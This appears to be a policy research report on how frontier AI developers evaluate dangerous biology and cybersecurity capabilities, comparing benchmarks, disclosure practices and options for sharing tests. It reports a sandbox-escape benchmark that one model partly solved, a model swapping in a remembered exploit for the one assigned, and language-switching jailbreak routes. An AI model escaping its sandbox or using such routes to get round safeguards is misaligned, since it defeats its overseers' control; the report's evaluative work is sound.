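OpenAI suspects that GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench came partly from memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded by using a different published flaw it remembered. OpenAI therefore built its internal version of the benchmark from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory can't account for all of its progress. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

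The internal version gives OpenAI better evidence, but it doesn't help the other members unless OpenAI shares it. OpenAI would have to do so soon, because models trained after August 2026 might have those flaws in their training data. Each firm could instead build its own version from recent flaws, but the firms would then be repeating similar work.

OpenAI found that the public grading program for the SEC-bench Pro benchmark could not reliably determine whether a model had found the right cause of a flaw. It added a second AI agent to check the answers and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer so that others could use it. Until the maintainer adopts the change, a firm using the public grader is running a test slightly different from OpenAI's under the same name.

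Sandbox Bench would be much harder to share. All but one of its flaws are zero-days, and OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected software while the maintainers work on fixes. Sending the test to five competitors would give them a set of working targets. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaws, OpenAI could release the test safely, but models may have learned about the flaws by then.

Sandbox Bench is also less useful to other developers because of its purpose. OpenAI built it to learn which parts of its own defences to strengthen in case a model tries to escape the environment where it is supposed to work. GPT-6 Astra solved ten of the 22 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. Separate testing makes sense here because each developer needs to learn about its own systems, which may run different software.

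### Evidence from real targets

OpenAI's strongest evidence for the Critical rating came from a test outside its benchmarks. Its experts gave GPT-6 Astra the source code and builds of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

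The model broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this build lacked some of the released product's protections, so they asked the model to try the official version, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. It also took full control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and hasn't named the products.

These assessments don't fit any of the Forum's five methods well. The experts didn't probe the model themselves, as they would in a red-team exercise, and the targets were real software instead of the simulated network used in a cyber range. OpenAI's current testing fits the Forum's advice on evidence better, because it matches two of the abilities that the Forum lists as strong signs of a threshold: finding a new zero-day exploit and attacking a hardened target from start to finish.

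The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI and got more mixed results. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results can both be right if Irregular has a stricter standard for "fully hardened" than OpenAI's experts do. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) supports OpenAI's judgement, reporting that both models succeeded in every completed run on the Zero Energy range with their cyber safeguards disabled.

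OpenAI has kept the Critical rating for later models, and Mowshowitz quotes its finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reach that level. The contents of the GPT-6.2 card have headings for tests of Critical cybersecurity abilities and for some "informational" assessments, but none for tests of High abilities. This is consistent with the decision to retire the High tests in September. Those tests included beginner's puzzles, which are unnecessary for a model that can exploit a hardened browser.

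### Whether the overlap has grown

If the other five firms had kept the benchmarks in the February table, OpenAI's changes would have reduced the number of pairs of firms that shared a benchmark from six to four. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would still have shared SWE-bench Verified with each other, but not with OpenAI. The three pairs that shared Cybench would have remained.

The other firms have probably changed their testing, however, and their choices could easily reverse the result. If each of them ran one of OpenAI's four public benchmarks, OpenAI would have a test in common with all five. If they all chose ExploitGym, all 15 pairs would share a test. The count can change this much because so few benchmarks are involved. One good test, adopted by every firm at about the same time, would give them a common measure. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*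 describes a government test suite that already provides one for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

The Frontier Model Forum didn't recommend a particular test for all its members. It ended its February report by saying that collaboration "remains essential" for developing standardised evaluation frameworks, shared red-teaming methods and common benchmarks.

OpenAI's account of its new tests doesn't indicate that the taxonomy prompted them. OpenAI groups the tests into automated evaluations, expert-led assessments and external evaluations, rather than using the Forum's five methods as headings. It calls the Sandbox Bench challenges "CTF-style", a term the Forum also uses, but security researchers talked about CTFs long before either organization did. OpenAI says it changed its tests because of saturation and contamination. The Forum warned about both in February, but OpenAI would have noticed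 them from its own scores.

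## Whether shared terms made results comparable

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google arrange their system cards under their own headings, so uses of the Forum's taxonomies are easiest to find outside its membership. Several researchers have cited the biology brief, but citations are weak evidence of influence because people often borrow a definition and then take a different approach.

### Who cites the taxonomies

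*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Forum's definition of a benchmark and then sets out its own scheme, which so far covers only bacterial threats. The scheme has five levels, from broad categories of activity in an attack down to the exact wording a tester types into the model.

Ackerman and colleagues wanted this detail because existing benchmarks spread their questions over many unconnected topics. A model might answer only 25 per cent of the questions on practical know-how correctly, but its low score would be misleading if those answers amounted to fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task. They also wanted to distinguish a state's scientists from a small terrorist cell, and to cover work that isn't biological, such as choosing a target. They took a sentence from the Forum but used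 almost none of its structure. The Forum's biology taxonomy has no label for the kind of attacker and doesn't break down steps such as "build".

The case for influence is stronger with STREAM, a proposed standard for how developers should report their tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) refers readers to the Forum's biology taxonomy for the types of test. It limits the standard to one type, benchmarks, and argues that reports of red-team exercises and uplift studies need other details. But it takes its definition of an uplift study from a different paper, and researchers were already separating these methods before the Forum wrote its brief. The taxonomy probably shortened the paper's explanation without changing what it proposed.

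Shanghai AI Lab, which is outside the Forum, also lists the biology taxonomy among the references in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The lab reports risk in coloured zones, which the taxonomy doesn't have.

The Forum has also advised the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on a planned standard for testing AI. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) drew partly on the consensus in the Forum's technical reports. The comments show what the Forum wanted in the standard, but not what the institute adopted. The link in Europe is less direct. SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop biology tests for the European Commission's AI Office, in a consortium that includes Nemesys Insights, where Ackerman and several of his co-authors work. People who know the Forum's terms will therefore help to write an official set of tests,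 though they may not use those terms.

Even the Frontier Model Forum has used its terms inconsistently. In its March 2025 brief on reporting, it asks firms to state whether a test was a benchmark, a red-team exercise or a controlled trial, much as the taxonomy does. It also asks for the "scientific domain", by which it means biology or a branch of it, such as virology. In the taxonomy, published three months earlier, "domain" meant one of four things, such as scientific reasoning or automated processes, so a firm that followed both briefs would have to use the word in two senses.

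### What two results need in common

If two firms label their tests in the same way, a reader knows that the tests are of the same kind. To compare the scores, the reader also needs to know that:

- the models got the same questions or tasks, in the same format
- the testers used similar elicitation, including the tools and the number of attempts
- the tested versions were equivalent, for example both without safeguards
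- the same rules decided what counted as a correct answer
- any human baseline came from similar people taking the same test.

Many tests can't meet these conditions. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks are the only type of test that allows easy numerical comparison between developers. In the model cards that Epoch AI examined, benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biology tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. About half of the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic reported were therefore hard to compare, even with shared terms.

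The number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that OpenAI reported its capture-the-flag (CTF) results as "pass@12", which counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 12 is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93 per cent. Another firm that allowed an equally good model only one attempt could report 20 per cent.

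For multiple-choice questions on biological risk, OpenAI used "consensus@32", in which the model answers each question 32 times and the tester marks only its most common answer. A model that picks the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each of three wrong ones 20 per cent of the time would usually get the question right under this rule. This method is a legitimate way to look for a model's best performance, but its scores can't be usefully compared with scores from a single try.

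The Future of Life Institute also compared which versions of their models the firms tested. OpenAI and Anthropic had both used "helpful-only" models, which have no safety training to make them refuse, but the institute found no mention of such versions from Google DeepMind or Meta. If those two firms tested models that could refuse, refusals may have lowered the models' scores.

Firms' capture-the-flag (CTF) tests also contain different puzzles. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes 23 private challenges that Anthropic developed with the security company Irregular. Anthropic's model attempted them with a terminal, a code editor and standard hacking tools. If it had solved 15 of the 23 and OpenAI's model had solved 65 per cent of OpenAI's internal collection, the two rates would be almost the same, but nobody outside the firms could tell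 which model was better at hacking.

### The same virology test in three reports

Results from tests with the same name may not be comparable. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found versions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Google used an early set of questions and asked the model to choose the one correct answer. Anthropic used the format that SecureBio recommends, in which the model must select every correct statement.

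SecureBio's format is much harder. With five statements, a guesser has a one in five chance of picking a single correct answer but only a one in 31 chance of picking the right combination. OpenAI reported a score of 59 per cent for o3, the same as for the earlier o1, so the new model seemed no better at virology. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

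If Anthropic had reported 44 per cent for Claude Opus 4, a reader comparing the two system cards would have put o3 15 points ahead, although the models would have tied on SecureBio's version. The reader could not have corrected for the format by subtracting a fixed amount, because o3 scored 15 points lower on the harder version and o1 scored 24 points lower.

The human baseline also makes results hard to compare. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini had, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison favours the model.

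To make their scores on this test comparable, all three firms would have needed to agree on its format and questions, which the taxonomy doesn't cover. Agreeing that the test is a benchmark, and even that it covers hazardous biological knowledge, would not make the scores any more comparable.

### What the Forum advises firms to disclose

Readers could allow for some of these differences if firms described their tests in full, but some details would be dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information hazards, where the details themselves could help someone cause harm, from attention hazards, where a report alerts people to a threat they might not have considered. Its March 2025 brief sorts the contents of a biology test into three tiers:

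- **Tier 1, the public.** This covers the research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. Firms should give full methods and results for public benchmarks.
- **Tier 2, trusted networks.** Government agencies, trusted researchers and other AI developers may see complete threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and the elicitation techniques.
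- **Tier 3, private disclosure.** Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets should go only to people who need them to act, such as the model's developer or a national security agency.

The Forum's rule is precautionary. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm there.

Elicitation was the contested item. Many experts wanted firms to publish their elicitation methods, but the Forum found too little agreement and put the item in Tier 2. The worry about publishing is reasonable, since a good method for drawing out a model's best performance in biology is also useful to someone planning to misuse the model. The Forum suggests publishing a rough description instead, such as the number of hours spent or whether the model had tools. Readers could then see when elicitation efforts were very unequal, but they couldn't adjust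 the results for the difference.

Other developers count as a trusted network, so OpenAI could explain its elicitation methods to Google without making them public. The Forum also lists itself as one channel firms might use to share private test sets. Members may therefore be better able to compare results than outsiders are.

The right disclosure tier can also depend on the result. If a model crosses a capability threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts consulted by the Forum wanted more openness when a firm claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that others can check the claim. Both positions make sense for security, but together they reduce public detail as models become more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic now treat several of their models as past their thresholds for helping novices, so they have a good reason to disclose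 less about the models that readers most want to compare.

### How STREAM grades reports

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM from an earlier checklist and revised it with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the test's construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of results. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it, and nothing otherwise.

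Each STREAM criterion has minimum requirements for half credit and further requirements for full credit. For example, a developer earns half credit on the threat criterion by stating which ability the test measures and what type of threat actor it considered. For full credit, it must also explain why the test is a suitable measure. STREAM therefore covers the threat actor, which the Forum's taxonomy leaves out.

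Under STREAM, developers get credit only for information in the report itself, so a human baseline published in a benchmark's original paper doesn't count unless the developer repeats it. Developers can withhold sensitive details without losing credit if they show them to an independent party and include a statement from that party. The scores reflect only the reporting, so a developer could score well by describing a poor test thoroughly.

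Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped to write STREAM, applied it to the same three reports. Two of them graded most of the tests separately, and all three then settled their disagreements and sent the results to the firms for comment. Only one did the initial grading for Gemini. Reed and colleagues give results for individual tests, counting a partly satisfied criterion as met:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
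|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench subset (its highest) | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test and a test of weapons knowledge (its highest) | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. For instance, a benchmark graded by computer has no human graders to describe.

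The firms would do much better if they copied one another's reporting practices. In their overall count, Reed and colleagues found 16 of the 23 criteria partly met in at least one report, and eight fully met in at least one. On the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but omitted the human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human score but omitted confidence intervals. All three could have filled those gaps without inventing a new practice or revealing a secret.

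Every report missed the same seven criteria. No firm gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation, or the result that would have changed its conclusion. Omitting elicitation details is consistent with the Forum's tiers, but omitting examples isn't. The Forum had recommended publishing one question from each benchmark, with any hazardous words removed. OpenAI released its o3 report only four weeks after that advice, which may have been too soon to act on it, but Google had more than three months. The Forum's members had agreed on this step, which was specific, easy and useful for comparison, but three of them didn't take it.

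These grades describe three reports from 2025, which Reed and colleagues chose because they were unusually detailed. Reports from Amazon, Meta or Microsoft might have received worse grades, and the firms' reports may have improved since. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues more broadly that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why strong results in biology and cybersecurity should count as evidence of safety, a problem that better reporting of scores would not fix.

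Some outside evaluators already report more of the test conditions. SecureBio, for example, reported running four question-and-answer benchmarks on the more recent of two pre-release versions of a model, with the reasoning effort set to "xhigh". Another evaluator with the same access could try to repeat the tests.

### The differences that remained in 2026

In October 2026, 22 months after the Forum published its biology taxonomy, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that biology tests were still difficult to compare between providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differed. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, considered every company with duties under the Act, so its finding isn't specific to the Forum's members.

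The taxonomy deals with only one of those three differences, methods, and it names the methods without making them more alike. GovAI recommends that providers report uplift in a standard format. This would help readers find the relevant figures, but the figures would still not be comparable if one firm measured uplift against the tools of 2021 and another against those of today.

GovAI also found that providers give less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, in which approved users get a model with fewer restrictions. These programmes also affect whether results are comparable. Two firms could run the same test on equivalent public models and get the same score, while one of them also offered a much less restricted version to hundreds of laboratories.

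In its February 2026 report on cybersecurity, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers' elicitation methods for CTFs are not standardised, which "makes it difficult to compare evaluation results between different developers". It also warns that because firms judge "significant" uplift differently, it could be harder to establish benchmarks comparable across organisations. The Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) suggested that harmonised practice might also help with baselines.

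These admissions are in tension with the Forum's definitions. In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum defined benchmarks partly by their aim of giving results that are "comparable across models". Results are comparable when one tester runs a benchmark on many models, but when each firm runs it on its own model, comparability depends on choices that the definition doesn't mention.

The defence of the taxonomies is that firms needed a starting point. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in its general brief that tests differed substantially in "methods, purpose, and terminology", and called a shared understanding of them a "key first step". This argument has some merit. A committee that wants to standardise elicitation for CTFs must decide which tests count as CTFs, and McCaslin and colleagues could hardly have written a standard for benchmarks without separating them from uplift studies. If a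 reader mistakes a safeguard evaluation for a test of maximum capability, details about grading will not make the comparison valid.

Agreed definitions are not strictly necessary for comparing results, since SecureBio could compare o1 with o3 whatever OpenAI called the test. Definitions matter more for writing rules that many firms can follow, but the Forum has been slow to move beyond them. Its cybersecurity report identifies the elicitation problem without proposing a solution.

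The Forum has gone further with safeguards. Ferreira reported that it proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks in November 2026. Firms could use the scale to compare jailbreaks, as long as their red teams applied it in the same way.

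## What dividing the tests would have required

Comparable results would have been useful to the member firms, but they would not have divided any work. To get from a classification to divided testing, the firms would also have needed:

1. a map of gaps, showing which threats the existing tests miss
2. an assignment of work, saying which firm builds and maintains which test
3. an exchange of tests or results
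4. enough trust in what they received to stop doing the same work themselves.

The Forum has published a good deal that is relevant to classifying the tests, and some rules for exchanging information. It does not appear to have published a plan for which member firm would run which tests, or any guidance on when one firm may rely on another's testing.

### The promised map

In principle, the map is simple to make. Suppose a threat model describes a novice who tricks a company into supplying DNA and then fails to grow the virus. In the biology taxonomy, getting the DNA falls under acquisition and growing the virus under build. An expert could look up which tests cover each step and what methods they use. If several benchmarks covered growing the virus but nobody had run a controlled study of it, the missing study would be a gap.

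The Frontier Model Forum listed this exercise among its next steps in December 2024. Its list of publications, which runs to the end of July 2026, includes no such map. The Forum published another biology taxonomy in July 2025, but it classifies measures against misuse. The closest substitute is the appendix to the May 2025 thresholds brief, which matches methods to abilities. The appendix shows that an uplift study is suited to testing whether a model can help troubleshoot protocols, but it doesn't show whether anyone has run a good study of that kind.

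The map may exist privately. The Forum's experts discussed threat models at their bi-monthly meetings, and the Forum says it will publish material on biological threats only after domain experts have reviewed it. It would have an obvious reason to withhold a list of attack steps that no developer tests, since the list would suggest where safeguards are least proven. The firms could use a private map as easily as a public one, but it would be unavailable to outside researchers, who had written most of the biology benchmarks in the Forum's 2024 appendix.

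In July 2026 the Forum published two briefs that each describe a gap. One of them, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, deals with language. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and tests for weapons and cyberattacks are especially concentrated in English. An attacker whose request fails in English can translate it into a language in which the model has had little safety training, or mix two languages in one prompt. English tests may also underestimate a model that can draw on technical literature in other languages.

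The promised map would probably not have shown this gap, because neither taxonomy records the language of a test. A virology benchmark would have the same labels in English and in Telugu.

Language would be a sensible way to divide the work. A good test needs native speakers who are also experts in the relevant weapons or in cybersecurity, and the Forum warns that such people are scarce. Six firms each looking for a Telugu-speaking virologist would compete for very few people. The Forum sees a "growing need for shared multilingual evaluation infrastructure", but it doesn't suggest that its members split up the languages. It calls government AI institutes natural partners for the work.

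Some of those institutes have already worked together on a project of this kind. Singapore's institute led joint testing with government bodies from eight other jurisdictions. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages to test models' safeguards. Automated grades differed substantially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A firm therefore can't fill the gap just by translating an English benchmark and using another model to grade the answers.

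The other July brief covers AI agents that operate specialised biology software. Many of these tools are hard to use without training in both biology and computing. An agent could choose the tool, prepare its inputs and explain its output for a novice, and it could help an expert design something more dangerous than before. The Frontier Model Forum wants tests of whether agents can carry out long workflows with these tools, rebuild a restricted tool from published papers, or restore abilities that a tool's makers removed for safety.

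According to the Forum, "no single entity can manage these intersectional risks independently". It asks AI developers, toolmakers, governments and researchers to refine the tests together, but gives none of them a particular task.

Both briefs are more useful than the taxonomy was to someone designing a new test, because they describe specific weaknesses in current testing. But they don't replace a map of which abilities are tested. A firm couldn't tell from either brief whether anyone tests for help with releasing a pathogen. No test in OpenAI's or Anthropic's recent lists mentions that ability by name.

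### Assignment, exchange and reliance

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes threat modelling as a "distributed effort" by developers, independent researchers and domain experts, but nobody assigns the work among them. Each developer does its own research, commissions studies or draws on others' findings.

Each firm would have to make an ongoing commitment to its assigned tests, because tests become less reliable as their questions get into training data. The Forum recommends renewing them on a schedule for this reason in its brief on languages. A firm responsible for virology would have to give the other five a new virology test every year or two, and they would need some remedy if the test was poor. The Forum has no obvious remedy to offer, because its membership criteria don't require a firm to build or run any particular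 test.

The main instrument for exchange is the information-sharing agreement of March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, the agreement covers three kinds of information: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain access to a model, and "capabilities of concern", including those related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI could use it to warn Google that a model had learned to do something dangerous. Google would then know what to look for, but would still need a test to find it. Test sets are not among the three kinds, although the Forum's reporting tiers allow for sharing them privately.

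A firm can rely on a rival's test much more easily than on a rival's result, which describes the rival's own model. If the firm receives the test questions, it can read them, try them on a model whose abilities it already knows, and decide whether they work.

The one recognised way to use an old result for a new model is a relative capability assessment, which compares the new model with one already judged safe. In its April 2025 report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum also allows comparison with a model made safe by particular safeguards, if the developer adds similar safeguards to the new model.

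The Forum's description doesn't require the older model to come from the same firm. A firm might therefore avoid a controlled study by showing that its new model consistently scores below a rival's released model on biology benchmarks. But the comparison would fail if the two firms had run the benchmarks differently, and the Forum warns in the same report that developers may implement and score them inconsistently. The method also becomes less reliable near a threshold, where a small rise in score may mean real progress toward a dangerous ability. It would therefore save work mainly on weaker models, which need the least testing.

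### Building tests and running them

Sharing could save work because several firms can run a test that only one of them built. The biology taxonomy has three methods and four domains, which make 12 combinations, not counting the six steps within hazardous biological knowledge. If six firms each wanted one test for every combination, they would build 72 tests working alone, but only 12, or two each, if they shared.

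The six firms would still need 72 runs, because each of the six models has to take all 12 tests. That total assumes one model per firm, so a firm that released three models a year would have to run all 12 tests three times.

Let *b* be the cost of building a test and *r* the cost of running it once. Working alone, the firms spend 72*b* + 72*r*. If they share, they spend 12*b* + 72*r*. The saving is 60*b*, which as a share of the original cost is

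5/6 × *b*/(*b* + *r*).

Sharing saves 75 per cent if building a test costs nine times as much as running it, about 42 per cent if the two cost the same, and about 8 per cent if running it costs nine times as much as building it.

Benchmarks are the best candidates for sharing, since experts may spend months writing the questions but a computer can then run them on a model quickly. Most of the effort in a red-team exercise is the time experts spend with the particular model. A controlled study needs new participants for each run, although firms could share its design, materials and ethical review.

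The firms could reduce the total below 72 runs by following the Forum's suggestion to run the most realistic studies only occasionally and apply the findings to representative models. If they shared one controlled study per domain, four studies would replace 24 and the total would fall to 52. Each firm would have to accept that the tested model was similar enough to its own, and the firms have not shown that kind of reliance in public.

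A joint trial would require less trust. Six separate trials, each with 40 people using a model and 40 without, would need 480 people. One trial with six groups, each using a different model, and a single control group would need 280, and readers could compare the models directly. But the firms would need to have their models ready at the same time and settle their differences over what the control group may use.

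The example also makes the taxonomy look tidier than it is. A controlled study compares people, so it is poorly suited to automated processes, where the model does the work alone. A real plan might have fewer than 12 cells, with several tests in the important ones.

### What stood in the way

Legal duties are an obstacle to dividing the runs, at least in Europe. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to mitigate the models' risks, and a voluntary code sets out how they can comply. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer that signs must fully assess a model's risks before putting it on the market, partly by evaluating that model. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that elicitation must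 also be at least state of the art and match the model's expected use. A firm couldn't meet these commitments with results from a competitor's model.

A developer could meet the code's requirements with a competitor's test. Signatories to the code recognise the advantages of "sharing model evaluations methods and/or infrastructure". They may also avoid repeating work that is still valid, but only from earlier assessments of the same model. Some of the required research, such as literature reviews and forecasts, doesn't concern any one model. The code expressly lets developers use forecasts made with other providers to estimate how soon their models will reach a higher level of risk.

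According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code even requires signatories to have independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The European rules therefore hinder swapping results but favour sharing the tests. They can't explain why the firms didn't divide the work at once, because the code dates from July 2025, seven months after the biology taxonomy.

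California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are weaker evidence of an obstacle. At the June 2026 hearing where Meserole testified, Representative Delia Ramirez briefly described the two laws as requiring AI developers to provide information about their models' guardrails and to publish reports on safety incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. These duties wouldn't prevent a firm from using a test built by another firm. They might make it reluctant to rely on another firm's results, because it would have to answer for the information it gave, but that is an inference.

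The Forum has a documented concern about competition law, though not in connection with tests. Meserole told the subcommittee that the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. The members had not discussed how to counter it. In his written testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information firms may share under antitrust and export control law.

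The same caution probably affected talks about testing, but the legal risk presumably depends on what the firms agree to. If they exchanged results for unreleased models, they would learn about one another's products and perhaps their release dates. An agreement that no firm would release a model until another had finished its share of the tests would be riskier still. A common set of virology questions seems fairly harmless by comparison, and rivals in many industries write technical standards together. Competition law therefore explains the lack of shared results better than it explains the lack of shared tests.

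The Forum has written more fully about the danger of the tests themselves. Questions about weapons may contain details that would help an attacker, and each translator, translation service or grading platform that handles them adds another way they could leak. Export controls may limit who can see them in which country. The Forum reports that keeping advanced tests of this kind private is "increasingly standard". These risks are a serious obstacle to publishing a test, but a smaller one to exchanging tests between six companies that already keep such material secure. In its reporting tiers, the Forum includes other developers among the trusted recipients of detailed methods.

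The idea that commercial secrecy was an obstacle is mostly an inference. The April 2025 report shows how much access a thorough tester needs. Developers keep versions of a model with weaker safety restrictions, test it at several points in training, and have their testers work closely with the staff who do the later training. They may also use their plans for a model's design and size to decide how much testing it needs. A firm would be unlikely to show a rival any of this, but it would have to only if the rival ran the tests. It could receive a finished test without revealing anything about its model.

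Firms also have a practical reason to keep their own tests. Relative assessments work best when a developer has used the same benchmark, with the same prompts and tools, on several generations of its models. Google, for example, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. A firm that adopted a shared test would have to run it on its older models or lose the comparison. The Forum's report explains why consistency is important, but no firm has given this as its reason for refusing a common test. The problem would also shrink with time, because after two or three generations the firm would have earlier results on the shared test to compare against.

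Most of these obstacles apply to sharing results or access to models. Only the risk of leaks and the effort of switching apply strongly to sharing the tests, and neither seems serious enough to rule out sharing benchmarks. The firms could probably have shared much of the work of building tests if they had wanted to, while each still ran them all on its own models.

### The case for repeating tests

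It is less obvious whether the firms should have divided the tests. If six firms share one test for an ability instead of each building their own, a mistake in it affects all six rather than one.

Suppose all six models have gained the same dangerous ability, and any one test has a 10 per cent chance of missing it. With a single shared test, there is a 10 per cent chance that all six firms miss the ability. With six fully independent tests, that chance is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The real difference is much smaller, because the firms' tests are not independent. Several of the virology tests, for example, are probably based on SecureBio's. If one firm finds the ability, the other five benefit only if it warns them.

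The Forum's April 2025 report gives some reason to worry about shared mistakes. The Forum warns that developers often do too little to check whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and that experts may pick the wrong bottleneck. In its example, experts agree that thinking up new biological threats is one obstacle for attackers. A model fails a test of that ability but could still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested. If all six firms relied on that one test, they would all be reassured without good reason.

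A shared test is also more likely to leak. If each firm holding a test has a 2 per cent chance per year of accidentally training on it, the chance that at least one of six firms does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 per cent. That firm's score would then be too high, and the others might not know which score to distrust. Meserole's view that no single benchmark or method can fully capture what a model can do in cybersecurity also counts against relying on one shared test.

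These are good arguments for having several tests, but they don't justify the way the firms test now. Repeating a test catches a mistake only when someone can compare the results. When two firms give different virology tests to different models, they haven't strictly repeated anything, and neither firm can learn from a difference in scores whether its test is faulty.

SecureBio's retest of OpenAI's o1 and o3 was a useful repetition. It revealed progress that OpenAI's own version of the virology test had missed, because SecureBio ran the harder format on both models under the same conditions. Six firms testing six models separately would not have found that progress.

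Wide use of one test can also expose its faults. OpenAI improved the grading of SEC-bench Pro, for example, which could help every firm that uses the benchmark. Nobody outside a firm can improve its private tests in this way.

Testing models separately has another weakness that more repetition wouldn't fix. The Forum points out that an attacker could combine one model that is good at ideas with another that is good at practical details. Each might pass its own developer's test. To find the danger, someone would have to test the two models together, or at least compare their results for each step of the attack.

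A better arrangement would include some planned repetition. Two firms could independently build a test for each of the 12 combinations, and all six could run both. They would build 24 tests instead of 72, and any large disagreement between the two tests on the same model would be a reason to look for a fault. The number of runs would double from 72 to 144. That would be worthwhile for benchmarks, because each run takes few resources. It would be a very poor trade for controlled studies, where the firms would do better to run fewer, larger trials and review one another's designs before the trials begin.

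The firms would also need to know how much two competent teams differ when they assess the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum plans to find this out for its new jailbreak scale by checking whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly.

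## Testing that was pooled or handed to outsiders

The member firms have jointly paid for some new tests and let the same outsiders test their models, but they have no public plan for dividing the testing among themselves. Part of the money for the new tests came from the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum's four founding firms and several philanthropies set up in late 2023. The table covers the main cases, apart from tests by governments.

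| | Who pays | Who builds the test | Who runs it | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | AI Safety Fund | SecureBio | SecureBio and several firms | The public sees scores |
| Laboratory trial with 153 novices | The Forum, Sentinel Bio, the Packard Foundation | Active Site | Active Site | The public, after a safety review |
| SecureBio's pre-release assessments | SecureBio or the developer | SecureBio | SecureBio | The developer, then the public |
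| Datasets made through the information-sharing agreement | The Forum | The Forum, with members' information | Not public | Not public |

### Grants from the AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the AI Safety Fund alongside three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum later, are not listed as supporters. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, managed the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum then took over.

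The Frontier Model Forum's annual report lists $4 million in grants to 12 recipients in the first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in the second. The average grant was about $330,000 in the first round and $470,000 in the second. At most $2.8 million of the $12 million remains, and the Forum plans to spend it on narrow research projects.

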